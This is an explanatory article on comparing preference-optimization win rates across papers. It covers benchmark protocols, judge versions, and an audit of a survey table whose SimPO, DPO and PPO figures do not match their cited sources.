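# Comparing win rates from different papers in surveys of preference optimization

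## What a win rate measures and why surveys collect them

Preference optimization trains language models on comparisons. Developers gather pairs of answers to the same prompt, a person or another model marks the better answer in each pair, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The older method first fits a separate reward model that scores answers, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the pairs with a simple classification loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as easier to implement and more stable in training.

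DPO also made experiments easier to run, and many variants followed. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers this lower barrier to entry DPO's most important effect. Some variants change the loss only slightly. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduced one of these and compared it with DPO and seven other methods. Anyone who proposes a variant has to show that it beats its predecessors, usually by reporting a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge, now usually a strong language model, prefers the trained model's answer to a fixed reference answer. Surveys of the field then copy these percentages from many papers into one table, where they appear to be measured on the same scale.

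### The formula and a small example

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write the win rate of a tested model m over a baseline b as

winrate(m, b) = 100 · E_x[ f(z_m, z_b, x) ]

Here x is a prompt, z_m is the tested model's answer to it, z_b is the reference answer, and f is the judge's preference for z_m over z_b, on a scale from 0 to 1. E_x is the average over prompts. In practice, the win rate is the sum of the preferences divided by the number of prompts, times 100.

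Judges differ in the scores they return. In the first version of AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, the judge returns 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and, according to the documentation, 0.5 if the two answers are identical. The second version uses the probability the judge model assigns to the tested answer being better, so an answer that narrowly loses still gets partial credit.

| Prompt | Judge's probability for the tested answer | The same judgment as a verdict |
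|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 (identical answers) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Win rate | 42% | 30% |

The tested model wins one prompt, ties one and loses three. Its win rate is 1.5 / 5, or 30%, using verdicts and 2.1 / 5, or 42%, using probabilities. The answers and the judge's preferences are the same in both columns. The rates differ by 12 points because, with probabilities, the three losses add a total of 0.7 instead of 0, and the win adds 0.9 instead of 1.

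If the two models swap places, a win rate of 30% becomes 70%. A model compared with its own stored answers scores 50%. So 50% means parity with one particular set of reference outputs, and a reader who doesn't know which set learns very little from it.

### A number with no method in it

The formula includes the prompts, the judge, the reference outputs and the tested answers, but not the training method. Changing any of these four inputs can change the result a lot, even if the training method stays the same.

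A model's win rate depends on the prompts, the reference outputs, the instructions the model is given, and the judge. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with DPO to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the dataset's own about 61% of the time. On news articles, the same model won 36% of the time, again against the dataset's own summaries. Alpaca-7B, an early open model, has a win rate of 26.5% on the first AlpacaEval leaderboard, where it is compared with OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. In Dubois and colleagues' table for the second version, where it is compared with GPT-4 Turbo, its win rate is 2.6%. The judge changed too, so the new reference model may not account for the whole drop. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, it scored 22.9% against its own ordinary answers, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it scored 64.3%.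 Rewording the judge's instructions changed the win rate by seven points in one of the DPO paper's tests.

The training method affects the win rate only through z_m, which also depends on the starting model, the training data and the settings used to generate the answers. Meng and colleagues applied DPO to four starting models and got 15.1%, 18.2%, 26.8% and 40.3% on one benchmark with one judge. The preference data also differed between some of these runs, so the starting model may not explain the whole spread. Lambert calls the choice of algorithm far less important than the initial model and the data. The method still matters, but a win rate for DPO is hard to interpret unless the starting model and test conditions are also given.

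### The standard protocols

Most recent papers use the same few public benchmarks, each of which fixes the prompts and recommends a judge and, if needed, a reference. Meng and colleagues used a common combination, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and list the main choices behind each. The table adds the first AlpacaEval because older papers report it and the name alone does not show which version a paper used.

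| Benchmark | Prompts | Reference outputs | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 | 805 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Win rate |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Raw and length-controlled win rate |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80, with two turns each | None | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Rating from 1 to 10 |

The 805 AlpacaEval prompts come from five existing collections of instructions and are mostly simple, according to the AlpacaEval leaderboard page. The software shuffles the order of the two answers before the judge sees them, since judges tend to favour whichever comes first. Version 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent, became the default in January 2024. Two months later the maintainers made the length-controlled (LC) win rate the default figure. It uses a regression to estimate what the win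 rate would be if both answers were equally long. Many papers report both the LC and the raw figure, and a single survey column headed "AlpacaEval 2" may contain either.

Arena-Hard was designed to have harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) began with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. They removed duplicates, non-English prompts and longer conversations, sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics, and had GPT-4 Turbo score each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. They then took two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics, for a total of 500.

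The scoring also differs from AlpacaEval's. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then rates the pair on a five-point scale from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. It does this twice per prompt, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. Li and colleagues then fit a Bradley–Terry model to the judgments, which gives each language model a strength and uses the difference between two strengths to determine how often one should beat the other. The published win rate is still measured against a fixed opponent, but it comes from this fit, in which strong preferences count more than slight ones, so it can't be calculated by dividing the number of wins by 500.

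One model can therefore have several win rates. The SimPO model that Meng and colleagues trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a released chat model, has an LC win rate of 44.7% and a raw win rate of 40.5% on AlpacaEval 2, and a win rate of 33.8% on Arena-Hard. They take the generally lower Arena-Hard figures as a sign that the benchmark is harder. That seems right, especially since small models do worse on Arena-Hard even though the opponent there, GPT-4-0314, looks weaker than the one on AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4-0314 has a raw win rate of only 22.1% on AlpacaEval 2.

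MT-Bench scores appear in the same tables, but they rate one model's answers without comparing them with another model's. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. The judge grades each turn from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of the 160 grades. Zheng and colleagues expected these grades to miss subtle differences between models and to shift more than pairwise results when the judge changes.

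The SimPO results support both concerns. Among the ten models that started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MT-Bench grades from GPT-4 Turbo ranged from 6.7 to 7.0, while LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 26.0% to 44.7%. The DPO model scored 7.0 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 8.0 with GPT-4, a larger difference than the spread between methods under either judge. Meng and colleagues attribute MT-Bench's poor separation of methods to the small number of questions and the grading of single answers, and they acknowledge that small differences may be due to chance.

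An average rating, such as 7.0, cannot be converted into a win rate because it doesn't show how two models compare on each question. Two models with the same average may split the questions evenly, or one may win most of them by a little and lose a few badly. Someone who has both models' grades for every question can count how often each scores higher, as Zheng and colleagues did to check whether grades and direct comparisons agree.

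Earlier papers often had no stored model answers to compare with, so they used whatever the dataset supplied. The DPO paper's summarization test compared the model's summaries with summaries written by people. Its dialogue test used Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. Each conversation ends with two candidate replies and a label for the one that a human preferred, and the test compared the model's reply with the preferred one. GPT-4 judged both tests. The 61% from the summarization test is thus a win rate as the formula defines it, but it measures how often a model beats a person's summary of a Reddit post, which is very different from how often a chatbot beats GPT-4 Turbo.

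### Why the field relies on win rates

The simplest reason to use win rates is that open-ended prompts have no answer key. A program can check a sum but cannot easily check a travel blog post, and Zheng and colleagues report that traditional metrics, which count overlap with a reference answer, also work badly here. "Direct Preference Optimization" uses win rates for the same reason. In one artificial task, writing film reviews with a positive tone, a classifier had produced the preference labels, so the same classifier could compute the true reward of every answer. No such function exists for summaries and conversation, so the paper reports win rates for them.

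Language models can replace human judges, who are slow and expensive. According to the AlpacaEval documentation, a thousand comparisons cost $300 and take about ten hours with human judges, but cost under $14 and take less than half an hour with its original GPT-4 judge. GPT-4 is also a fairly good substitute. On MT-Bench questions, excluding ties, it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time.

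Win rates are common because they are convenient. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) go further in *Preference learning made easy*, arguing that some form of win rate is the only sound way to evaluate a model using preference data alone. They start from the contents of such data (a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one) and set two conditions on any score.

The first condition, preference-consistency, concerns the simplest case, with one prompt, one answer from the model and one comparison answer. In this case, the score must rise whenever the probability of preferring the model's answer rises. Otherwise a model could get a high score for an answer that people like less.

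The second condition, prevalence-consistency, requires a score to weight answers by how often the model produces them and prompts by how often they occur. If a model gives answer A nine times out of ten and answer B the tenth time, its score must be nine tenths of the score for A plus one tenth of the score for B. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and mixtures of comparison answers.

Any model, set of prompts or source of comparison answers is a mixture of single cases. Prevalence-consistency makes the total score a weighted average over those cases, and preference-consistency makes each case's score an increasing function, h, of the preference probability. A score that meets both conditions is therefore the average of h over prompts, answers and comparison answers. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this average is the ordinary win rate.

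Other common measures fail one condition or the other. Ranking accuracy, the share of stored pairs in which the model rates the better answer higher, ignores how often the model would write those answers, if it would write them at all. Average reward works only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which they may not. The DPO loss can improve while the win rate falls, because a model can get better at ordering the stored pairs while drifting towards bad answers that the data do not contain. Researchers therefore cannot settle which method is better by comparing training curves, and have to generate answers and have someone judge them.

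This argument is a convincing defence of win rates in general if its assumptions hold. It takes preferences as given, so it does not address the problem of judges rewarding style over accuracy, a failing that the AlpacaEval documentation reports in its own judges. Strictly, it does not cover the LC win rate either, because that figure is corrected for the judge's preference for length and so depends on more than which output the judge prefers.

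More importantly for anyone building a table, the argument lets the user choose the prompts, the comparison answers, the source of the preferences and the function h. Changing h can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge prefers model A with probability 0.6 on every prompt, and model B with probability 0.95 on half the prompts and 0.15 on the other half. The ordinary win rates are 60% and 55%, so A leads. If h is the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), the averages are 0.41 and 0.60, so B leads. Both scores satisfy Zhang and Ranganath's conditions. Their theorem is a good reason for every paper to report a win rate, but it doesn't show that win rates from two papers are on the same scale.

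A survey that takes one prominent figure from each method's own paper can mislead readers about which method is better and by how much. Such a survey might list DPO at 61%, from the Reddit summaries, and SimPO at 44.7%, from AlpacaEval 2, which would put DPO far ahead. Yet when Meng and colleagues ran both methods on AlpacaEval 2 from the same four starting models, SimPO had the higher LC win rate every time, by 3.8 to 6.4 points. They invented SimPO, so their result calls for some caution, though they say they tuned every rival method thoroughly. The size of a lead is even less reliable, because it can change with the test data. Rafailov and colleagues compared their DPO model with one trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and the same DPO model led the same PPO model by 4 points on Reddit posts and by 10 on news articles.

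## Trace each number in the survey table to its source

Surveys repeat win rates from other papers, and a reader can check the protocol behind a number only by finding the paper that first reported it. Tracing therefore comes before every other check. It is also the easiest, since it takes no computing power and little statistics. Sometimes it is the last check possible, because without a source the reader can't identify the judge or starting model behind the figure.

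### How surveys present results

Some surveys mostly avoid the problem. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) list the loss functions of about twenty methods in one table and the available preference datasets, with their sizes, in another. Neither table ranks the methods, and a formula copied from a paper doesn't depend on who judged the answers. When Xiao and colleagues compare performance, they often use words instead of numbers. For example, they write that TR-DPO, a variant that updates DPO's comparison model during training, "significantly outperforms standard DPO" in dialogue and summarization. This wording doesn't suggest false precision, but it omits the judge and the starting model, so a reader who wants to rely on the claim still has to check the original paper.

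*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* includes new experiments. It applies a range of DPO variants to four starting models, using the training setup of Meng and colleagues, and tests the results on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of benchmarks whose answers a program can check. Every row comes from one team and one setup, so readers can compare rows directly. However, these experiments don't measure win rates, and a method can rank differently on the two measures. ORPO, a method that combines ordinary fine-tuning and preference learning in a single stage, came first on three of the leaderboard's tests, covering instruction-following, reasoning and mathematics. In the SimPO paper, ORPO has a lower LC win rate than DPO from all four starting models.

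The third approach causes the trouble. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out to combine findings from more than 50 papers and tell practitioners which method to use. Their results table has nine rows, each with a method, a "base model", an LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2, scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, and a training cost. Most rows also have a score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The table omits the judges, the reference outputs and the decoding settings, and there is no warning that rows may come from different conditions. The caption also mentions safety results on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dialogue data, but the table has no such column.

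This table is small enough to check row by row and looks much like tables elsewhere, but one table can't show how common these problems are.

### Checking one table row by row

Raheja and Pochhi posted the survey on 3 January 2026, and the figures below come from that first version. Seven of the nine rows are for a model they call "Llama-3-8B". The SimPO paper is the obvious place to look for these numbers, because they cite it for the SimPO rows and it also tests four of the other methods on Llama 3.

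The label is ambiguous because Meng and colleagues used two models that fit it. In their Base setting, they fine-tuned Meta's pretrained Llama-3-8B on a public collection of chats before any preference training. In their Instruct setting, they started from Meta's released chat model. They later repeated the Instruct experiments, using a stronger reward model to choose the better and worse answers for the training data. The table compares the survey's LC win rates with all three sets of results, in percent.

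| Method | Survey, "Llama-3-8B" | Base | Instruct | Instruct, later labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 15.2 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| PPO | 28.4 | – | – | – |
| DPO | 25.1 | 18.2 | 40.3 | 48.2 |
| IPO | 24.8 | 14.4 | 35.6 | 46.8 |
| KTO | 23.6 | 14.2 | 33.1 | 34.1 |
| ORPO | 26.3 | 12.2 | 28.5 | 38.1 |
| SimPO | 31.5 | 22.0 | 44.7 | 53.7 |

(IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared one, and KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs.)

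In each row, the survey's figure differs from all the others. The survey's numbers all fall between the Base and Instruct results, but they aren't averages of the two, which would be about 29 for DPO and 20 for ORPO. They don't match the raw win rates either, which for DPO are 15.5% in the Base setting and 37.9% in the Instruct setting. The nearest set in the SimPO paper is for a different model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, with LC win rates of 17.1% before preference training, 26.8% for DPO and 32.1% for SimPO. Those still don't match the survey's numbers, and the Arena-Hard results aren't close, with 21.0% for that SimPO model and 34.1% in the survey.

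The order of the methods also changes, which matters more than a uniform shift because it can change which method a reader chooses. ORPO beats DPO by 1.2 points in the survey, but in the SimPO paper, which the survey cites, it trails DPO by 6.0 points in the Base setting, 11.8 in the Instruct setting and 10.1 with the later labels.

The maths scores also change in different directions. In the survey, all six methods slightly improve on the GSM8K score of 72.1% that the model had before preference training. Meng and colleagues found large losses. In their first Instruct experiments, the score fell from 68.7% to 49.8% with DPO and 50.7% with SimPO. In the Base setting, it fell from 46.3% to 38.7% with DPO and 31.5% with SimPO. They list the drop in maths performance among their limitations. Someone relying on the survey would conclude that preference training does not harm maths performance.

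The survey's citations don't lead to another source for most of these rows. For PPO, it cites the 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues that introduced InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback. The number cannot have come from that paper, which predates AlpacaEval and appeared about two years before Meta released Llama 3. The papers cited for DPO and IPO are from 2023, also before Llama 3. The row for the model without preference training has no citation. The papers cited for KTO and ORPO are both from 2024, so their dates don't rule them out, but the survey's figures differ from every Llama 3 result that Meng and colleagues report for those methods. The mismatch is clearest for SimPO, because the cited paper tests it on Llama-3-8B and reports different numbers.

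The remaining two rows are for Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model from Google. In the SimPO row, the LC win rate of 72.4% and the Arena-Hard win rate of 59.1% match the SimPO paper. The row also has an MT-Bench score of 8.5, but the paper reports no MT-Bench score for this model. The GSM8K cell is empty, although the paper reports 88.0% on a version of that test without worked examples. The last row credits its 76.7% to the paper that introduced WPO, another DPO variant, and that number can't be confirmed from the SimPO paper.

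Raheja and Pochhi introduce the table as a summary of empirical comparisons and describe no training runs of their own. The survey doesn't explain the mismatches, and the numbers alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

### What the survey concludes from the table

Raheja and Pochhi recommend SimPO as the default for most practitioners, calling it the best trade-off between simplicity, stability and performance. Their decision guide gives it the highest mark in five of eight situations, including limited computing power and concern about long-winded answers.

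The recommendation doesn't rest on the table alone, and part of it holds up when checked against the sources. SimPO beats DPO on LC win rate in every setting that Meng and colleagues tested. It also trains faster, since it needs no second model in memory. They measured a run time about 20% shorter than a standard DPO implementation's, which is consistent with the survey's figures of 1.2 times the compute of ordinary fine-tuning for SimPO and 1.5 times for DPO. But the survey gives SimPO a larger lead on Llama 3 than the paper does. The survey puts it 6.4 points ahead of DPO, while the paper reports leads of 3.8 points in the Base setting, 4.4 in the Instruct setting and 5.5 with the later labels. The paper does report a 6.4-point lead, but on a Mistral model.

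The comparison with PPO is less well supported, because the PPO figure has no identifiable source. According to the survey, SimPO beats PPO by 3.1 points, even though PPO requires four to eight times the resources of ordinary fine-tuning. If true, this would be the strongest argument in the table for using SimPO. But Meng and colleagues explicitly left a comparison of SimPO with PPO to future work. The survey's text cites two studies that compare PPO with DPO, but it doesn't connect either one to the PPO row, and a comparison with DPO wouldn't settle how PPO does against SimPO.

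The Gemma rows could mislead even though two of their cells are accurate. The table lists SimPO at 31.5% on one model and 72.4% on Gemma, but the Gemma block has no row for DPO or for the model before preference training, so a reader can't tell how much of the 72.4% was there before training. The SimPO paper reports that Gemma-2-9B-it starts at 51.1% and that DPO brings it to 67.8%. Adding those rows would show that SimPO leads DPO by 4.6 points on Gemma, much like its lead on Llama 3.

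Raheja and Pochhi's table has no column for preference data, though they report a reason to add one. Citing Ivison and colleagues, they write that better preference data brought an improvement of 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO brought 2.5%, and they suggest that the field may be working on the wrong variable.

### Finding the primary table

Tracing a number starts with finding the table where the people who ran the test reported it. The citation next to a method's name often doesn't lead there, because it usually credits the method's inventors. DPO was published in 2023, before Llama 3 was released, so a DPO result on Llama 3 has to come from a later paper, most likely one that introduced a rival method and used DPO as a baseline. It helps to search for the method, starting model and benchmark together, and to check dates early to rule out papers written before the model existed, although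 a revised version of such a paper might include the result.

It helps to compare the source table with the paper's appendix, because the two can disagree. In their main results for the Llama 3 Base setting, Meng and colleagues give LC win rates of 12.1% for RRHF, 12.3% for SLiC-HF and 10.8% for CPO, three older alternatives to DPO. Their appendix assigns the same numbers differently, with 10.8% for RRHF, 12.1% for SLiC-HF and 12.3% for CPO. CPO is therefore the worst of the three in the main results and the best in the appendix. The rows for DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO agree in both places, so the audit above isn't affected. To include the other three methods, a survey's writers would have to ask Meng and colleagues which values are correct or print both.

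### Matching the setting

A number in the survey table can come from the right paper but the wrong cell. The SimPO paper reports at least four LC win rates for SimPO applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct: 38.8%, 44.6%, 44.7% and 53.7%. The 44.7% comes from the first version of the preference data. The other three come from a comparison of learning rates, and the highest is for the model released with the later labels. The 44.6% and 44.7% are almost identical but come from different training setups, so a near match is weak evidence that the number came from the right cell. Matching several cells in the same row is much stronger evidence.

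The same care helps when combining results from two papers. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several proposed improvements to DPO into one method, also starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each training prompt, it generated five answers and used a reward model called ArmoRM to pick the best and the worst. Meng and colleagues first used a weaker model, PairRM, for their labels and switched to ArmoRM later. A *RainbowPO* result is therefore most comparable to the 53.7% column, although the 44.7% column would fit equally well based on the starting model alone. *RainbowPO* also used two judges, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so a survey has to record which judge's figure it took.

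Win rates reported under the same benchmark name can measure different things. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) proposes MMPO and reports LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for models with between 135 million and about a billion parameters. It compares each model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model it started from, instead of GPT-4 Turbo's, and averages the results over two judges. A win rate of 50% in this paper therefore means that preference training made no difference on average, while on the standard leaderboard it would mean that the model matched GPT-4 Turbo.

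The authors warn that their win rates are not comparable across model sizes, since each size has its own opponent. This warning is in the text around the tables, so a survey that copies only the numbers will omit it. The authors also report win rates both at the point where a model's win rate is highest and at the point where it does best on a set of general capability tests. The choice of point can matter a great deal for an unstable method. In one experiment, SimPO fell from an early peak of about 37% to between 5% and 20%. A survey that takes peak results from one paper and final results from another will favour the first paper's methods.

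### Telling re-run baselines from copied ones

A paper that introduces a method can get results for older methods by training and testing them itself, or by copying numbers from an earlier paper or a public leaderboard. A re-run baseline shares the new method's protocol, so the difference between the two is a within-paper contrast. A copied baseline keeps its original protocol, so the paper's table can mix protocols in the same way a survey's table can.

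Meng and colleagues re-ran and tuned their baselines, but they didn't always use the original training setups. ORPO can train directly from a pretrained model, without a separate fine-tuning stage. Meng and colleagues started it from the same fine-tuned model as the other methods, which they say gave better results. They also trained KTO with a different optimizer (the algorithm that updates the model's weights) than its inventors used. These choices make comparisons within the paper fairer, but a survey should attribute the KTO and ORPO results to Meng and colleagues' setups.

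Both kinds of number can appear in one paper. A short table near the start of the SimPO paper lists the models its authors trained, in bold, beside well-known models from the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, such as Claude 3 Opus at 40.5%. Copying the figures into a spreadsheet removes that distinction.

When a paper doesn't state where its baselines came from, a description of how the authors trained each baseline suggests a re-run, as do released checkpoints. If several figures match an earlier paper's to the decimal point, they were almost certainly copied, because two independent training runs would rarely produce the same win rates throughout. Identifying copied figures also helps avoid counting evidence twice. If three papers list DPO at 40.3% and two of them copied it from the third, the survey has only one measurement, and the agreement between the papers doesn't corroborate it.

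### Marking what can't be traced

Some cells will remain without a source. Deleting their numbers hides the problem, and replacing them without saying so creates another, so a survey should visibly mark these cells "untraced" and leave their numbers out of any ranking or average. "Untraced" is the right word because the numbers may still be correct. The marks in the audited table would look like this.

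| Cells in the survey | Result of the search | Entry in a corrected table |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO on Gemma 2: LC and Arena-Hard | Both match the cited paper | Keep, and name the setting |
| SimPO on Gemma 2: MT-Bench | Cited paper has no such score | Untraced |
| SimPO on Llama 3: LC | Cited paper has other figures | 22.0 (Base) or 44.7 (Instruct) |
| DPO on Llama 3: LC | Cited paper is older than Llama 3 | 18.2 (Base) or 40.3 (Instruct), marked as a re-run |
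| ORPO on Llama 3: LC | Differs from every re-run found | 12.2 (Base) or 28.5 (Instruct), marked as a re-run |
| PPO on Llama 3: LC | Cited paper is older than Llama 3, and no re-run found | Untraced |

The replacement numbers have to come from the same column. Combining SimPO's Instruct result with DPO's Base result would put SimPO 26.5 points ahead, even though both numbers were copied correctly from the same paper. Using either column alone puts DPO back above ORPO and leaves the table without a result for PPO.

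## Check which model judged

Once a number has a source, the next step is to find which model judged it. "GPT-4" isn't precise enough, because OpenAI released several dated versions that grade differently. Meng and colleagues had two of them grade the same models on MT-Bench, which rates single answers from 1 to 10. These are the grades for six of the ten models in their Llama 3 Base setting.

| Model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | Difference |
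|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 5.2 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| DPO | 6.5 | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| IPO | 6.5 | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| KTO | 6.3 | 7.8 | 1.5 |
| R-DPO | 6.6 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| SimPO | 6.6 | 7.7 | 1.1 |

(R-DPO is DPO with an added penalty on length.)

GPT-4 gave all ten models higher grades than GPT-4 Turbo did, by 0.9 to 1.5 points. DPO training raises a model's grade by about as much, 1.3 points with one judge and 1.1 with the other. A survey that took the starting model's grade from GPT-4 and DPO's grade from GPT-4 Turbo would show DPO making the model slightly worse, from 6.6 to 6.5.

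Subtracting a constant doesn't correct for the difference between judges, because the gap varies by model. IPO leads KTO by 0.2 points with GPT-4 Turbo but trails it by 0.4 with GPT-4. R-DPO ties for first with GPT-4 Turbo and is sixth with GPT-4. With only 80 questions, some of these changes in rank may be due to chance, but chance wouldn't raise all ten grades by about a point. Meng and colleagues consider GPT-4 Turbo the more accurate judge, which is a reason to prefer its grades, but that doesn't help a reader whose other sources used GPT-4.

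### Version, prompt and output format

A judge consists of a model, a prompt and a rule that turns the model's output into a number. Changing any of them can change the result even if the answers stay the same.

Changing the version of the judge model can greatly change its verdicts. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested this on a different task, accepting or rejecting scientific papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus, and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini. Repeating the test with the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers, so chance can't explain the drops.

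If a new version of the judge is stricter but otherwise the same, scores like MT-Bench's change the most, because the judge grades each answer separately. In a pairwise comparison, the stricter standard applies to both answers, so much of the effect should cancel. But a change in which qualities the judge rewards will still shift win rates. If the new version gives less weight to length or formatting, models with long, heavily formatted answers will win less often.

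The judge's prompt can change while the model's name stays the same, as in the DPO paper's test of reworded instructions. *Who Drifted* (2026), which is about telling a change in a system from a change in its judge, includes an experiment that replaces the judge model but keeps its prompt. Another experiment keeps the model but makes the prompt harsher, asking for "an exacting, skeptical evaluator" instead of "a strict evaluator". Readers couldn't detect this second change if a paper named only the model.

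The output format matters because two formats can turn the same judgment into different scores, as verdicts and probabilities did in the earlier example. A new version of a model can also handle the format badly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that the scores from Mistral 3.2 collapsed while its written reasons for them remained intact. Reading a sample of those reasons would not have revealed the problem.

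AlpacaEval gives each complete judge configuration a name: "alpaca_eval_gpt4" for the first version of the benchmark and "weighted_alpaca_eval_gpt4_turbo" for the second. A survey should copy that name if a paper gives it, since it identifies the model, the prompt and the format. The software version is worth copying too. The release notes for AlpacaEval 0.6.2 list a return to the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as a bug fix, so at least one earlier release probably used a different version.

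### The SimPO checkpoints with a new judge

In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) proposed a variant of DPO that adjusts one of its coefficients during training. They considered testing it on Arena-Hard but could no longer use the original judge. In an appendix, they tested the effect of a substitute by rerunning Arena-Hard v0.1 with GPT-4.1 as the judge, using the Llama-3-Base checkpoints that Meng and colleagues had released. The reference model was still GPT-4-0314.

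| Model | Original judge | Rank | GPT-4.1 | Rank | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 23.4 | 1 | 20.1 | 3 | −3.3 |
| IPO | 17.8 | 2 | 13.4 | 6 | −4.4 |
| R-DPO | 17.2 | 3 | 14.5 | 5 | −2.7 |
| DPO | 15.9 | 4 | 16.3 | 4 | +0.4 |
| KTO | 12.5 | 5 | 10.3 | 8 | −2.2 |
| ORPO | 10.8 | 6 | 12.4 | 7 | +1.6 |
| SLiC-HF | 6.0 | 7 | 7.7 | 9 | +1.7 |
| CPO | 5.8 | 8 | 22.4 | 2 | +16.6 |
| No preference training | 3.3 | 9 | 26.4 | 1 | +23.1 |

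The starting model ranked last in the original figures but ranks first in the new ones, so by the new figures every method made it worse instead of improving it.

Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the disagreement. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here the squared differences add up to 138, so ρ = 1 − 828/720, or about −0.15. Knowing the original ranking tells a reader almost nothing about the new one.

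But two models cause most of this. The correlation is +0.21 without the starting model and +0.82 without both the starting model and CPO. The other seven models' scores changed by less than five points each. This would be odd if the judge were the whole explanation, because a judge that was more lenient overall should have raised all nine scores, and one biased against preference-trained answers shouldn't have raised CPO's by 17 points.

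Preference optimization may have trained these models to write answers that score better with older versions of GPT-4 than with GPT-4.1, but that doesn't explain why a weak model should win a quarter of its comparisons with GPT-4-0314 when GPT-4.1 is the judge. With the original judge, Meta's own chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, won only 22.3%. Two teams also found that starting models trained by the same recipe were weak on AlpacaEval 2. Qu and colleagues report a raw win rate of 3.7% for theirs, close to the 4.6% that Meng and colleagues report.

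Several other explanations are worth testing.

Qu and colleagues don't give the chat template or decoding settings for this re-run, or say whether they generated new answers or reused old ones. A wrong chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's) can ruin a model's answers. But a mistake that affected all nine models equally would hardly raise one of them by 23 points. The mistake would have to leave the starting model and CPO unaffected and damage the other seven, which could happen if the released checkpoints came with different template files. Even then, GPT-4.1 would have to be much more lenient than the old judge, by just enough to bring the seven damaged models back to roughly their old scores.

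A later version of Arena-Hard's code might weight strong preferences differently. Suppose the old code counted a strong preference three times and the new code counted it once. A model would gain the most if all its wins were slight and all its losses were strong, and even then a score of 3.3% would rise to only about 9%. An adjustment for length or formatting could raise the score of a model with short, plain answers by more, but Qu and colleagues don't mention applying one.

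Meng and colleagues found that CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, and they suspected that Arena-Hard favours long answers. If GPT-4.1 favours length more than the old judge did, that might explain CPO's result. It doesn't explain the starting model's result, because that model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is lower than its length-controlled one, which usually means the answers are short.

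The losses for CPO, ORPO and SLiC-HF all include a term for imitating the better answer, as in ordinary fine-tuning. This term might have kept CPO closer to the starting model than other methods, but the ORPO and SLiC-HF models came seventh and last when GPT-4.1 was the judge.

Even if the SimPO paper's mislabelling of RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO extended to its Arena-Hard results, swapping the rows would change little, because all three win rates are between 5.8% and 6.3%.

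**Chance.** The 95% confidence intervals in the re-run are about ±2 points or narrower. The starting model and CPO also took the first two places on Arena-Hard v2.0, which has new prompts and a new reference model. GPT-4.1 was again the judge.

None of these explains the result well, and neither does the judge alone. The most likely cause seems to be a problem with the generated answers combined with a real change of judge, though that is partly a guess. If Meng and colleagues still have their original Arena-Hard answers, this could easily be tested by having GPT-4.1 judge them. A score near 3% for the starting model would mean that Qu and colleagues' answers were different, and a score near 26% would mean that the judge made the difference.

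Qu and colleagues conclude that results from the new setup may not be directly comparable with the old ones, and they left Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation. A survey can print the two columns side by side, but it shouldn't treat the newer one as a correction or fill gaps in one from the other. Some rankings are the same with both judges. SimPO beats DPO with both, although its lead shrinks from 7.5 points to 3.8. The ranking of IPO and DPO changes, with each winning once.

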